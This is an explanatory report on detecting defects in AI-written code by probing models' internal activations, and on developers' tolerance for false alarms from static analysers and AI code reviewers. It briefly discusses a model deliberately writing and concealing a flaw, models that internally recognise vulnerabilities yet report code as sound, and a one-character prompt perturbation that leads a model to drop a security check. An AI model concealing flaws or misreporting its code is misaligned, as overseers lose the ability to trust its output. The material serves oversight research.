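# Using a model's internal recognition of code defects to oversee the code it writes

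## What it means for a model to recognise a defect in its own code

A large language model that writes code computes long lists of internal numbers for every piece of text it processes. These numbers never appear in its output, but some of them tend to differ between sound and faulty code. Researchers can train a small classifier on them and use its score to flag code for a second look, including code that the same model labels as fine when asked.

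People are interested in this method because so much code now needs checking. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) cites audits that found at least one security weakness in 24–29% of the Python and JavaScript snippets that AI assistants produced, and notes that human security review does not grow as fast as the code does. An automatic signal could help teams choose which changes a person reviews, if it does not raise more false alarms than developers will tolerate.

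In this report, a model "recognises" a defect if its activations differ between defective and sound code in a way that a classifier can detect in code it wasn't trained on. The term does not imply awareness or intention.

### Functional bugs and vulnerabilities

A defect is a fault in code, and a functional bug is a defect that makes the program's behaviour differ from its specification. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, define correctness as adherence to the specification, which a test suite can check. In their example, the task is to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list. A model's attempt runs and reads naturally, but it returns the wrong total because it starts at position 1 and steps forward by two, adding the odd numbers at odd positions instead.

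A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit, and code can contain one while passing every functional test. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, asked the model DeepSeek-Coder 33B for a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. With the original prompt, the model's function checked that every file would land inside that folder. When the researchers changed one character of the prompt, from "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left the check out. The second version still unpacks ordinary archives, but if an attacker sends an archive containing a file with the path ../../etc/passwd, the function will write that file outside the folder.

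Security engineers sort such flaws by type in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where CWE-022 covers access to files outside a permitted folder and CWE-089 covers SQL injection. A CVE number, which looks similar, identifies a single disclosed vulnerability.

The benchmark in that experiment runs both a functional test and a security test on each task. Qwen3-Coder 30B wrote working Python for 88% of the unaltered prompts, but Python that both worked and passed the security test for only 56%. A perfect detector of functional bugs could still miss every case where the code worked but failed the security test.

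### Hidden states, directions, probes and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model common in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so it produces 6,400 hidden states for a function 200 tokens long. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Code that a model has just written therefore goes through the same layers as code that a user pasted in, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record the hidden states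 in both cases.

Suppose a researcher has many pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty, each pair written for the same task. The researcher runs every program through the model, records one hidden state for each (at the last token, say), and subtracts the average for the faulty programs from the average for the correct ones. The result is a direction, a vector v in hidden-state space. A new program with hidden state h gets the score

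score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

which measures how far h lies along v. A high score means that the program resembles the correct examples. The subtraction keeps everything that differs systematically between the two groups, though, so if the faulty programs also happen to be longer, the direction will partly measure length. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared this recipe with an alternative that keeps only the axis along which the pairs differ most. They varied the wording of the prompt and the token position as well, and no single combination came out best across models and benchmarks. The signal is partly a product of how one extracts it.

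A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training the probe does not change the model.

Probes need labelled examples of the property in question. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active parts:

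h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a strength that cannot be negative. During training, a penalty on the strengths pushes most of them to exactly zero for any given token. Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature. Nobody specifies in advance what the features stand for, so researchers work that out afterwards by looking at the texts on which a feature "fires", meaning that its strength is above zero.

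### The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known example of such a feature for faulty code comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The researchers noticed one feature in the smallest autoencoder because it fired on a typo.

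The error was in a short Python function that should add two arguments, "left" and "right", but whose last line referred to "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously over the misspelt name. To test whether this was specific to Python, the researchers put the same mistake into C and into Scheme, which has a very different syntax, and the feature fired again. It did not fire on the words "turn rihgt" in a request for walking directions, which they tried in order to see whether it detected typing errors in general. It also fired on code errors other than misspellings, including 1/0 and a function call to repeat a message minus one times. Other texts that activated it contained overflowing arrays, attempts to add a string to an integer, and assertions of plain falsehoods such as 1==2.

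The evidence so far shows that the feature responds to errors. To test whether the model's later computation depends on it, Templeton and colleagues set the feature to chosen values while the model ran. They gave the model a correct addition function and set the feature to three times its highest observed value. The model then produced a false error message saying that it could not add two integers. Next, they gave it the function with the misspelt variable and set the feature far below zero. The model printed 3, the answer the function would have returned if the name had been right. When they added another input marker to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function without the mistake, though the researchers warn that this last effect is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

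The result has clear limits for oversight. Templeton and colleagues say they have not established that the feature covers all forms of error, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of error. They also had difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires when its subject is present, which an overseer needs to know. Most of the faults in their examples would crash the program or stop it from compiling, so trying to run it would expose them. None of their examples resembles the sum over the wrong positions, which is harder to catch.

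The same model has a separate feature for vulnerabilities. When the researchers increased the activation of this "unsafe code" feature, the model wrote code that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic buffer overflow. Other models show a similar separation. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) extracted one direction for security and another for functional correctness and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.02 and 0.09 in two general-purpose Llama models and between 0.19 and 0.44 in three models specialised for code. Security directions for different programming languages were more similar to each other, at 0.58 or above. A probe for bugs will therefore not necessarily detect vulnerabilities.

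### Decodable, used, said and forecast

Reports that a model "knows" its code is wrong can rest on four quite different findings.

In the weakest sense, a model recognises a defect if the defect is decodable, meaning that an outside classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the model's hidden states. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that in models of ordinary language, hidden states can encode a property even when the model's task does not require it. So a successful probe does not establish that the model uses what the probe finds.

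Showing that a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention, such as forcing the code error feature up or down. The results of interventions sometimes differ from what the probe suggests. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a probe for the truth of factual statements into sparse autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features in both groups changed the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, while removing features found only in the probe's group changed it on about 6%.

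Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, found a comparable gap with code. They gave models short Python programs whose output was a single digit, and trained a probe at each layer to recover that digit. They also copied the hidden state into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the program, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, when both methods succeeded, the probe recovered the digit an average of 10.7 layers earlier, more than a third of the model's depth. With deeper chains of function calls, the probe still found the answer at about the same layer, but the share of programs for which the model's own layers could use it fell from roughly 79% to 40%. The experiment shows that the gap exists in code, but it tested for a program's output and did not measure the gap for defects.

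A detector can work with decodability alone, since an overseer needs a score that tracks defects, not an account of the model's reasoning. Whether the model uses the information matters more to anyone who wants to change the code by changing the hidden states. It also affects how far to trust the wording of some papers. Wendlinger and colleagues write that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities while generating them. Their evidence includes hidden states that point away from the security direction on insecure tokens, such as where a password function relies on the weak hash MD5. This shows that the flaw is decodable, but their stronger evidence is that adding the direction to the hidden states changed which code the model produced.

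A model may recognise a defect internally and still not report it when asked. In the example of the odd numbers, CodeLlama 7B assigned a higher probability to the wrong program than to the right one, and its stated confidence did not favour the right one either. However, the direction that Ribeiro and Devanbu extracted from its hidden states did favour the right program. Wiryadi measured the same gap for vulnerabilities, using five models and pairs of real functions from before and after a security fix. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict, the models gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of pairs. A probe on the same models' hidden states ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 61–67% of pairs where the fix changed a single function. Part of the difference comes from reducing a judgement to one word. When Wiryadi compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after letting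 the model reason step by step, the probe still did better for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

Finally, a probe can predict failure before the model writes any code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) recorded a small Qwen model's hidden state at the last token of each of 444 programming problems and used it to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, meaning that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. The prediction cannot be recognition of a defect, because there is no defect yet. Di Cicco controlled for length but not for difficulty, and a probe that had only learned to detect hard problems would do well on this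 test. The probe would also give the same score to every program the model might write from one prompt.

Forecasts of insecure code also show this limit. Sternfeld and colleagues predicted missing input checks from the prompt's hidden state with an average AUROC of 0.753, but only 0.674 for flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak algorithm. They conclude that these local flaws call for intervention while the model is writing.

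### Three cases for oversight

How much internal signals can add depends on whether the model recognises a defect and whether it reports one. In the simplest case it does both, so asking the model is enough. Reading its hidden states then gives at most the same answer with less compute or on a finer scale.

The internal signal is most useful when the model recognises a defect but does not report it. Wiryadi's pairs are the clearest evidence that this happens with real vulnerabilities. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) also found it in C and C++. Their probe's accuracy was low, at about 60% on a test set where guessing gives 50%, but the same models' direct verdicts on the same prompts were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate. A model that deliberately writes a flaw and conceals it would be another such case, if its hidden states still reveal the flaw.

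In the remaining case, the model does not recognise the defect, so a probe has nothing to read and the defect has to be found by tests, static analysis (programs that inspect code without running it) or people. A failed probe is only weak evidence of this case, because an overseer cannot easily tell it from a badly made probe. In Wiryadi's preliminary runs, the probe did no better than chance on weakness types found mostly in C and C++, and it is unclear whether the cause was the language, the weakness types or the small sample. Lbath and Amini did get a signal from C and C++ code, using different models, a different kind of probe and thousands of training pairs.

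### Reading the writer or reading a reviewer

An overseer can record hidden states in two places. The first is the model that writes the code, while it is writing. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes a system that runs a set of probes at every generated token and adjusts the hidden states as the code is written. This catches a flaw as early as possible but slows generation. A hidden state also reflects only the tokens so far, so while a function is half-written, it is impossible to tell whether a missing check has been left out or will come later.

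The other place is a reviewer model, which reads the finished code. Wiryadi argues for this arrangement because the most widely used coding agents are closed. A company that deploys one cannot see its hidden states, but it can run an open model over the agent's output and read that model's states instead. The reviewer does not have to write anything. Lbath and Amini pass each new function through an open model, together with a description of likely threats, warnings from a static analyser and information on which functions call which. They stop before the model's final layers, apply the probe, and get a score in about one second.

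When a separate model reviews the code, any recognition of a defect is the reviewer's rather than the author's. If the author is a stronger model, the reviewer's hidden states may contain no trace of a subtle flaw that the author's would have revealed.

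## How many false alarms developers will accept

A probe that flags suspicious code would be a new kind of alarm, but developers have worked with automatic defect alarms for decades. Static analysers print warnings, for example that a pointer may be null or that a function never releases a lock. These tools find real defects, but many developers ignore the warnings. The companies that built the tools, and researchers who interviewed and surveyed their users, have largely explained why. How developers respond to a warning depends partly on its accuracy, but also on when it arrives, whether they understand it and whether it comes with a fix.

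### When users stop trusting a tool

In 2002 the company Coverity began selling a bug finder that had started as a research project, and by the end of 2009 about 700 customers had licensed it. A sale usually began with a trial, in which the company ran the tool over customer code it had never seen, often millions of lines, and presented the warnings to the customer's staff a few hours later. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) reports that having more than 30% false warnings easily caused problems, because people ignored the tool and true bugs got lost among the false ones. The company aimed for less than 20% in its stable checkers, each of which looked for one type of error. When it had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it typically chose fewer false alarms.

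The 30% figure is a rule of thumb from sales and support work, not an experimental result. The pattern that Bessey and colleagues describe is more useful than the number. Users who distrust a tool dismiss its more complicated warnings as false, including correct ones, and then trust it even less. Early warnings matter more than later ones, because people tend to give up on the tool if the first three or so are wrong. One silly warning can also do more damage than several reasonable mistakes, because users conclude that the whole tool is stupid. A probe can make this kind of mistake too, by giving a high score to a function that any programmer can see is harmless.

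For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. When asked what share of an analyser's results could be false before they would no longer tolerate it, 90% accepted up to 5%, 47% accepted up to 15%, and 24% accepted up to 20%. Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for no more than 15–20%. That is generous given their data, since more than half of the respondents would not tolerate a rate of 15%, and about three quarters would not tolerate 20%.

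What developers say they will tolerate also predicts their behaviour poorly. Only 9% of respondents said they had used an analyser and then stopped. The main reasons they gave were that their team no longer required it, they had moved to a team or company that did not use one, or they could not find one that suited their needs. Respondents split almost evenly between preferring fewer false alarms (49.3%) and preferring more real bugs found (50.7%). Most (55%) would more readily accept false alarms that are easy to recognise as false than false alarms in critical code. A probe would meet that preference poorly, because a score alone gives the developer nothing to check.

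### Shares of warnings and false positive rates

Both sources use "false positive rate" to mean the share of warnings that are false. The axis of Christakis and Bird's graph reads "Percent of results that can be false positives", and Coverity's customers sorted the tool's error messages into true errors and false positives. In statistics and machine learning, the term means the share of sound items that are flagged, so readers could seriously misread these figures.

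Suppose an analyser checks 1,000 functions, of which 950 are sound, and issues 40 warnings, of which 8 are wrong. Then

share of warnings that are false = 8 / 40 = 20%

false positive rate = 8 / 950 ≈ 0.8%

The developer reads 40 warnings and finds that one in five is a false alarm. Nobody notices the other 942 sound functions, on which the tool correctly gave no warning, so they don't improve its reputation. Sound items are also hard to count. An analyser may warn about a line, a path through several functions or a combination of files, so there is no obvious total to divide the false alarms by.

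A tolerance of 15% therefore means that developers require at least 85% precision, not that they would accept a probe that flags 15% of all sound code. Converting between precision and the share of sound code flagged requires knowing how common defects are.

### Google's limit on ignored warnings

Google counts false alarms by what developers do about them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning that developers took no positive action on after seeing it. This includes correct warnings that developers fail to understand and then ignore, but excludes technically wrong warnings that prompt someone to make the code more readable.

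In one of their examples, a check for Java code flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, %s, but programmers kept using other kinds that work in similar functions. About once a week someone complained that the check was wrong, since they counted as many placeholders as arguments, but the check was right every time. The team changed the message to state that the function accepts only %s, and the complaints stopped. This reduced effective false positives without changing the analysis.

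At Google, a compiler check that breaks the build must produce no effective false positives. The errors it reports must be easy to understand and fix, and must concern correctness, not style. A check that comments on proposed changes during code review must keep its effective false positives below 10%. Sadowski and colleagues say that one of them first chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily". They kept it because developers seemed satisfied at that level and other companies had settled on the same cutoff for similar systems.

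Google enforces the review limit by tracking how developers respond to warnings. Each warning in its review tool has a "Not useful" button, and clicking it files a bug report with the team that owns the check. Reviewers can also click "Please fix", which asks the author of the change to deal with the warning. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for an analyser goes above 10%, the platform team switches the analyser off until its owners improve it. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" was clicked 250 times a day, a ratio of about 5%.

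Button clicks probably undercount effective false positives. Google's definition includes warnings that developers read but don't act on, and these may produce no clicks. A similar system for a probe should also count warnings that get no response.

### The same warnings at a different moment

Before Google had these rules, it tried three times to get its engineers to use FindBugs, an analyser for Java. In 2006 it ran the tool every night over the whole codebase and put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. Next, a small team sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the important ones. During a company-wide week of fixing bugs in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. The third attempt showed the warnings in code review,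 but engineers could customise what they saw, so colleagues looking at the same change saw different results. Effective false positives also made engineers lose confidence in the tool. Google dropped this approach in 2011, when it replaced its code review tool.

Facebook has the most direct evidence on timing. Its analyser Infer looks for crashes and similar faults in the company's mobile apps. At first Infer ran nightly over the whole Android codebase, and the team that built it picked out 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it. Developers fixed almost none of these issues, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's warnings were false. The team then kept the same analysis, with the same share of false alarms, but had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of what it reported.

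Facebook's developers gave two explanations. First, a warning about last month's code interrupts a developer's current work, and they have to relearn the old code before they can judge the warning. During review, the author already has the change in mind. Second, a review warning goes to the person who just wrote the code, while a nightly run may flag code whose author has left the company. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, since the nightly run covered old code and the review comments covered only new problems, but a rise from almost nothing to 70% is too large to be noise.

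Old code also has fewer serious problems left for an analyser to find. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, but only 21% of the same kinds of problem found in code already in the codebase. Sadowski and colleagues attribute this to a survivor effect, because testing and review have already caught most of the serious problems in existing code.

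Probes should be fast enough for most developers. In Christakis and Bird's survey, 21% of developers wanted results within seconds and another 53% would wait a few minutes. Lbath and Amini's probe takes about a second per function, which is fast enough to run on every change. Infer took up to 15 minutes on average and still had a 70% fix rate.

### Why a warning needs an explanation and a fix

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, most of them professionals at one large company. All 20 thought such tools were worth using, but 19 complained that they could not understand the results, 17 that the tools were hard to customise, and 15 that the tools did not fit the way they worked. Fourteen complained about the output, a category that includes false alarms and the large number of warnings. Some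 said false alarms would be less of a burden if the tools presented their output better.

The participants wanted to know what the problem was, why it was a problem and what to write instead. One received a warning against a particular way of raising an exception in Python but could not find out from the tool what was wrong with it. The most common difficulty was the lack of a good "quick fix", a correction that the developer can apply with a click. A few participants distrusted quick fixes because an automatic edit had damaged their code before or because they worried that one would change what the program does. Most of those who suggested a design for quick fixes wanted to preview the change before applying it.

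Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each complaint is among developers, but the much larger Microsoft survey gave similar results. The biggest complaint was that tools turn on the wrong checks by default, followed by bad warning messages and then too many false alarms. The lack of suggested fixes also ranked well above missed bugs, which came near the bottom. In the same survey, 54% of respondents said they would look through as many as ten suggested fixes to find the correct one.

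Coverity's users dismissed some correct warnings as false because they were poorly explained. Bessey and colleagues recall a programmer who insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array, which it does not. More often, people did not understand a report and marked it as false without looking further. The company therefore gave up some of its better analysis. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, because they were hard to explain to users, though not especially hard to find.

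Coverity had no such trouble with analysis that removed warnings, because users never see a suppressed warning and nobody has to explain it. The company made this analysis far more sophisticated than it had been in the research version.

### How developers respond to AI review comments

The first AI code reviewers got little response from developers, even though they explain their comments in ordinary language and can attach a corrected version of the code. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,486 comments that four such tools had made automatically on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, and 1,166 comments by people from the same 51 GitHub projects. They used language models to judge whether later edits to the file had carried out each suggestion, after checking this method against 150 comments that people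 had labelled.

Developers acted on 60% of the human reviewers' comments. They acted on 6.5% and 19.2% of the comments from the two AI tools that attached each comment to a specific block of code, and on 0.9% and 4.2% from the two that commented on a whole file. These percentages are of all comments, including summaries, praise and advice too vague to follow. Among comments with a specific suggestion, developers acted on about 75% from human reviewers and about 25% from the best AI tool. The tools ran on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so these results describe an earlier generation of AI.

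The figures for newer reviewers are much higher. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments that three coding agents had left in 341 Python projects. Developers marked as resolved 72.9% of the threads started by GitHub Copilot, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's. The improvement since the earlier study is probably real, but its size is unclear because the two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues looked for a change in the code, whereas Cynthia and colleagues counted clicks on GitHub's "resolve" button, which developers can click without changing any code.

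Here too, comments that included replacement code did better, drawing a positive response 75.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for comments without it. The gap was slightly wider for comments about functional faults, at 74.4% against 61.3%. A code suggestion was the strongest predictor of the response among the features Cynthia and colleagues tested, which included length, clarity and type of explanation. But all the features together predicted the response only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.58, so the response depends mostly on other factors.

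Developers reject some warnings because the code is that way on purpose. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice but left the thread open. In 112 of the remaining 356, the developer explained that the code was intentional. For example, an agent reported that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. Only 67 discussions involved a comment that was factually wrong. Developers will raise the same objection to a detector that judges code without knowing what the project is meant to do, however well it separates sound code from faulty code on a benchmark.

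Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, about 7%, received any reply. This supports the suspicion that developers click "Not useful" on only a fraction of the warnings they ignore.

Between 27% and 45% of the comments by these three agents remained unresolved, far above Google's limit of 10%. Developers may have become more tolerant, because clearly written comments are easy to skip and the good ones come with a ready-made edit. But resolution rates don't measure how many teams lost patience and turned the reviewer off, so they don't justify relaxing the limit.

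### When an AI agent receives the warning

All of these limits depend on a person reading the warning, which can no longer be assumed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies which found that most pull requests written by AI agents get no review, and that bots do more of the reviewing when there is one. Developers also asked an agent to deal with the comment in 23 of the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read.

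An agent will not start ignoring warnings after repeated false alarms, as a developer might, but it may change working code in response to them. Sonar, the company behind the analyser SonarQube, warns that an agent forced to fix a problem that does not exist can introduce real bugs or get stuck in a loop of needless changes. Sonar has an interest in this argument because it sells precise analysis, but the mechanism is plausible. An agent may rewrite a working function where a developer would lose a minute and leave the code alone.

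Google's measure would also fail if an agent acted on every warning, because the share of effective false positives would fall to zero even if the warnings were bad. A team that sends warnings to an agent therefore has to judge the edits, for example by running tests before and after. It also loses the complaints that Google's teams used to decide which messages to rewrite. These are reasons to limit false alarms at least as strictly for agents as for people whenever an agent can change code without a person checking the result.

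### What a score without an explanation can do

A probe gives the developer only a number, such as 0.93 for a function, without the type of defect, the line it is on or a fix. Scoring each token separately could narrow down the location, but the developer would still have to work out what was wrong there.

Suppose a probe flags 100 functions and 92 of them are defective. Only 8% of its flags are technically wrong, which is within Google's limit for review comments. But if developers find the defect in only 60 functions and dismiss the other 40 flags, 40% of the flags are effective false positives. These numbers are invented, but Coverity's and Google's experience suggests that something like this would happen. It would happen most with subtle defects, which are also the ones developers most need help with.

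So a bare score should not appear as a review comment. It could instead select functions for closer checking by a tool that can explain its findings, such as a reviewer model that writes a comment or a test generator that produces a failing test. The developer would then see the comment or the test, and the usual limit on false alarms would apply to it. This only works if the second tool can find the defect once the probe has pointed to the function, which is far from certain because models often fail to report vulnerabilities that their hidden states reveal. A score could also suppress weak warnings from an ordinary analyser. Suppressing warnings was the one kind of analysis that Coverity never had to explain, but it could hide real defects without anyone noticing.

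The least demanding use is to rank changes for human reviewers. Facebook did something similar with Zoncolan, an analyser that looks for security and privacy flaws in its server code. The most reliable types of warning went straight to the author as comments on the change. Less certain ones went to an on-call security engineer, and the rest stayed in a list that security engineers could search and filter. The company accepted more false alarms for security flaws than for style problems, because missing a security flaw does more harm.

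In a review queue ordered by score, a false alarm means that someone reads a sound change earlier than necessary. Nobody has to respond to the alarm or understand the score. Ranking a defective change near the bottom is a more serious error, especially when reviewers run out of time before they reach it. The new order helps if reviewers reach more defects than they did under the old order, such as first come, first served.

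At the other extreme, a check that blocks changes must produce no effective false positives, which a score with a cutoff cannot guarantee. When teams at Google asked for checks that could block a change, the checks were usually narrow rules for a team's own library or programming language, with no false positives.

| Use of the alarm | Share of warnings that may be wrong or ignored | What else it needs |
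|---|---|---|
| Blocking a change | None | A clear message and an easy fix |
| Commenting in review | Under 10% ignored; 15–20% wrong is the outer limit | An explanation, preferably with a suggested fix, while the author is still working on the change |
| Silently ordering a review queue | No fixed limit; the order must bring more defects within reviewers' reach than the existing one | No explanation, but some checks on the changes at the bottom |

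## Working out how accurate a detector must be

Software teams express their tolerance for false alarms as a share of warnings, such as Google's limit of 10% for review comments. Studies of probes rarely report that share. They report accuracy, AUROC or F1, usually on a test set where defects are far more common than in a real codebase. To tell whether a probe meets a team's limit, someone has to convert these figures into the share of warnings that would be false in that team's code.

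### Precision, recall, false positive rate and AUROC

A detector with a cutoff sorts code into four groups. True positives (TP) are defective items that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are defective items that it misses. False positives (FP) are sound items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are sound items that it leaves alone. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

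Recall depends only on the defective items and the false positive rate only on the sound ones, so neither changes when defects become rarer. Precision depends on both groups, so it changes.

Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 code changes, of which 50 are defective. The base rate is 5%. A probe with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 30 of the 50 defective changes and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so

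precision = 30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

Three out of four flags are false alarms, even though the probe judges 90% of the sound changes correctly.

AUROC does not use a cutoff. As a formula, with ties counted as half, it is

AUROC = P(defective scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. Most of that area lies at cutoffs no team would use, such as those that flag half of all sound code.

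### The false positive rate that a review comment allows

Rearranging the definitions, with b for the base rate, gives the highest false positive rate that is compatible with a required precision:

false positive rate = recall × b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision

For 90% precision at 60% recall and a base rate of 5%, the highest allowable false positive rate is 0.60 × 0.0526 × 0.111, or about 0.35%. The probe can therefore flag at most about 3 of the 950 sound changes, compared with 95 at a false positive rate of 10%. At 80% precision, the loosest limit that Christakis and Bird recommend, it can flag 7. Google's limit is stricter than 90% precision because Google also counts correct warnings as false positives when developers ignore them.

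AUROC alone does not determine how many defects a probe catches at such a strict cutoff. A common simplification is to assume that the scores of defective and sound items both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

recall = Φ(d − z), where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

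At a false positive rate of 0.35%, z is about 2.70. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 has a d of 0.54 and catches about 1.6% of defects, which is less than one of the 50. With an AUROC of 0.90, d is 1.81 and the probe catches about 19%, or nine defects. Catching 60% would take an AUROC of about 0.98.

Even 19% is too high, because the limit of 0.35% assumed 30 correct flags. With only nine correct flags and three false ones, precision falls to about 74%. To reach 90% precision, the probe with an AUROC of 0.90 needs a stricter cutoff, at which it catches only about 5% of defects. The probe with an AUROC of 0.65 has no practical cutoff that reaches 90%.

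Real scores may not follow normal distributions. A probe might give very high scores to one easily recognised flaw, such as a weak hash function, and score everything else almost at random. Its AUROC would be poor, but it could still catch a useful share of defects at a strict cutoff. Studies should report recall at a stated low false positive rate, so that readers do not have to infer it from the AUROC.

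Measuring such a low false-alarm rate takes a large test set. In a test of 100 sound programs, a single false alarm gives a measured rate of 1%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n sound programs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.35% would therefore take about 860 sound programs without a false alarm.

### How often AI-written code is defective

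The 5% in the example is an assumption. Published defect rates for AI-written code are much higher, but they are measured per snippet or benchmark task, and a team reviewing code needs a rate per change.

The audits that Wiryadi cites found at least one security weakness in 24–29% of snippets. The most recent figures for tasks come from Veracode (2026), a company that sells code scanners. It gave models ordinary programming requests with no instruction about security and tested the results for four types of flaw. In October 2026, it reported an average security pass rate of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing the best score of 73%. So the average model wrote a flaw in 38% of tasks and the best models in 27%.

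Pass rates differ widely between these types. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the breakdown with the previous edition's. Models passed 87.4% of the tasks on weak cryptography and 83.7% on SQL injection, but only 18% on cross-site scripting (putting untrusted text into a web page) and 12.6% on log injection (letting users write unfiltered text into a log file). To avoid log injection, a programmer has to follow the data through several functions. For a probe trained on all four types, the base rate of defects could therefore differ greatly from one type to another.

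The overall trend is less certain than the headline suggests. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in the summer, gave an average of 56% for 11 models on 80 tasks. The October edition covered 18 models, so part of the six-point gain may come from the newer models. Vonk also found that the four flaw types average 50.4% and the four programming languages 52.9%, both well below the headline 62%, and Veracode did not explain the weighting. The company described 68% as the previous high, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. Roughly four tasks in ten is a reasonable estimate from these figures, but a change of a few points between editions is not informative.

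The rate of functional bugs varies even more with the model and the task. Qwen3-Coder 30B failed the functional test on 12% of the unaltered prompts in Sternfeld and colleagues' benchmark, while a much smaller model, discussed below, failed about 70% of a set of basic Python problems.

The rate per merged change should be much lower, because tests and review remove some defects before a merge and most changes give the author no opportunity to write an SQL injection. A team can estimate its own rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of changes, but a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If the team finds 10 defective changes among 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. At 60% recall, the false positive rate it can tolerate then ranges from about 0.2% to 0.7%.

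The table shows how strongly the required accuracy depends on the base rate. The last two columns assume 60% recall and 90% precision, and the last also assumes normally distributed scores.

| Base rate | Where such a rate occurs | Precision at 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate | Highest false positive rate allowed | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Assumed, for well-tested code | 6% | 0.07% | 0.99 |
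| 5% | The 1,000-change example | 24% | 0.35% | 0.98 |
| 25% | Snippets in security audits | 67% | 2.2% | 0.95 |
| 38% | Veracode's tasks, October 2026 | 79% | 4.1% | 0.92 |
| 50% | A test set with equal numbers of each kind | 86% | 6.7% | 0.89 |

The same probe has a precision of 86% on a balanced test set and 24% on the 1,000 changes. Detecting defects is also easier in code straight from the model than in code that has passed the tests, although the tests would have found many of the defects the probe finds early.

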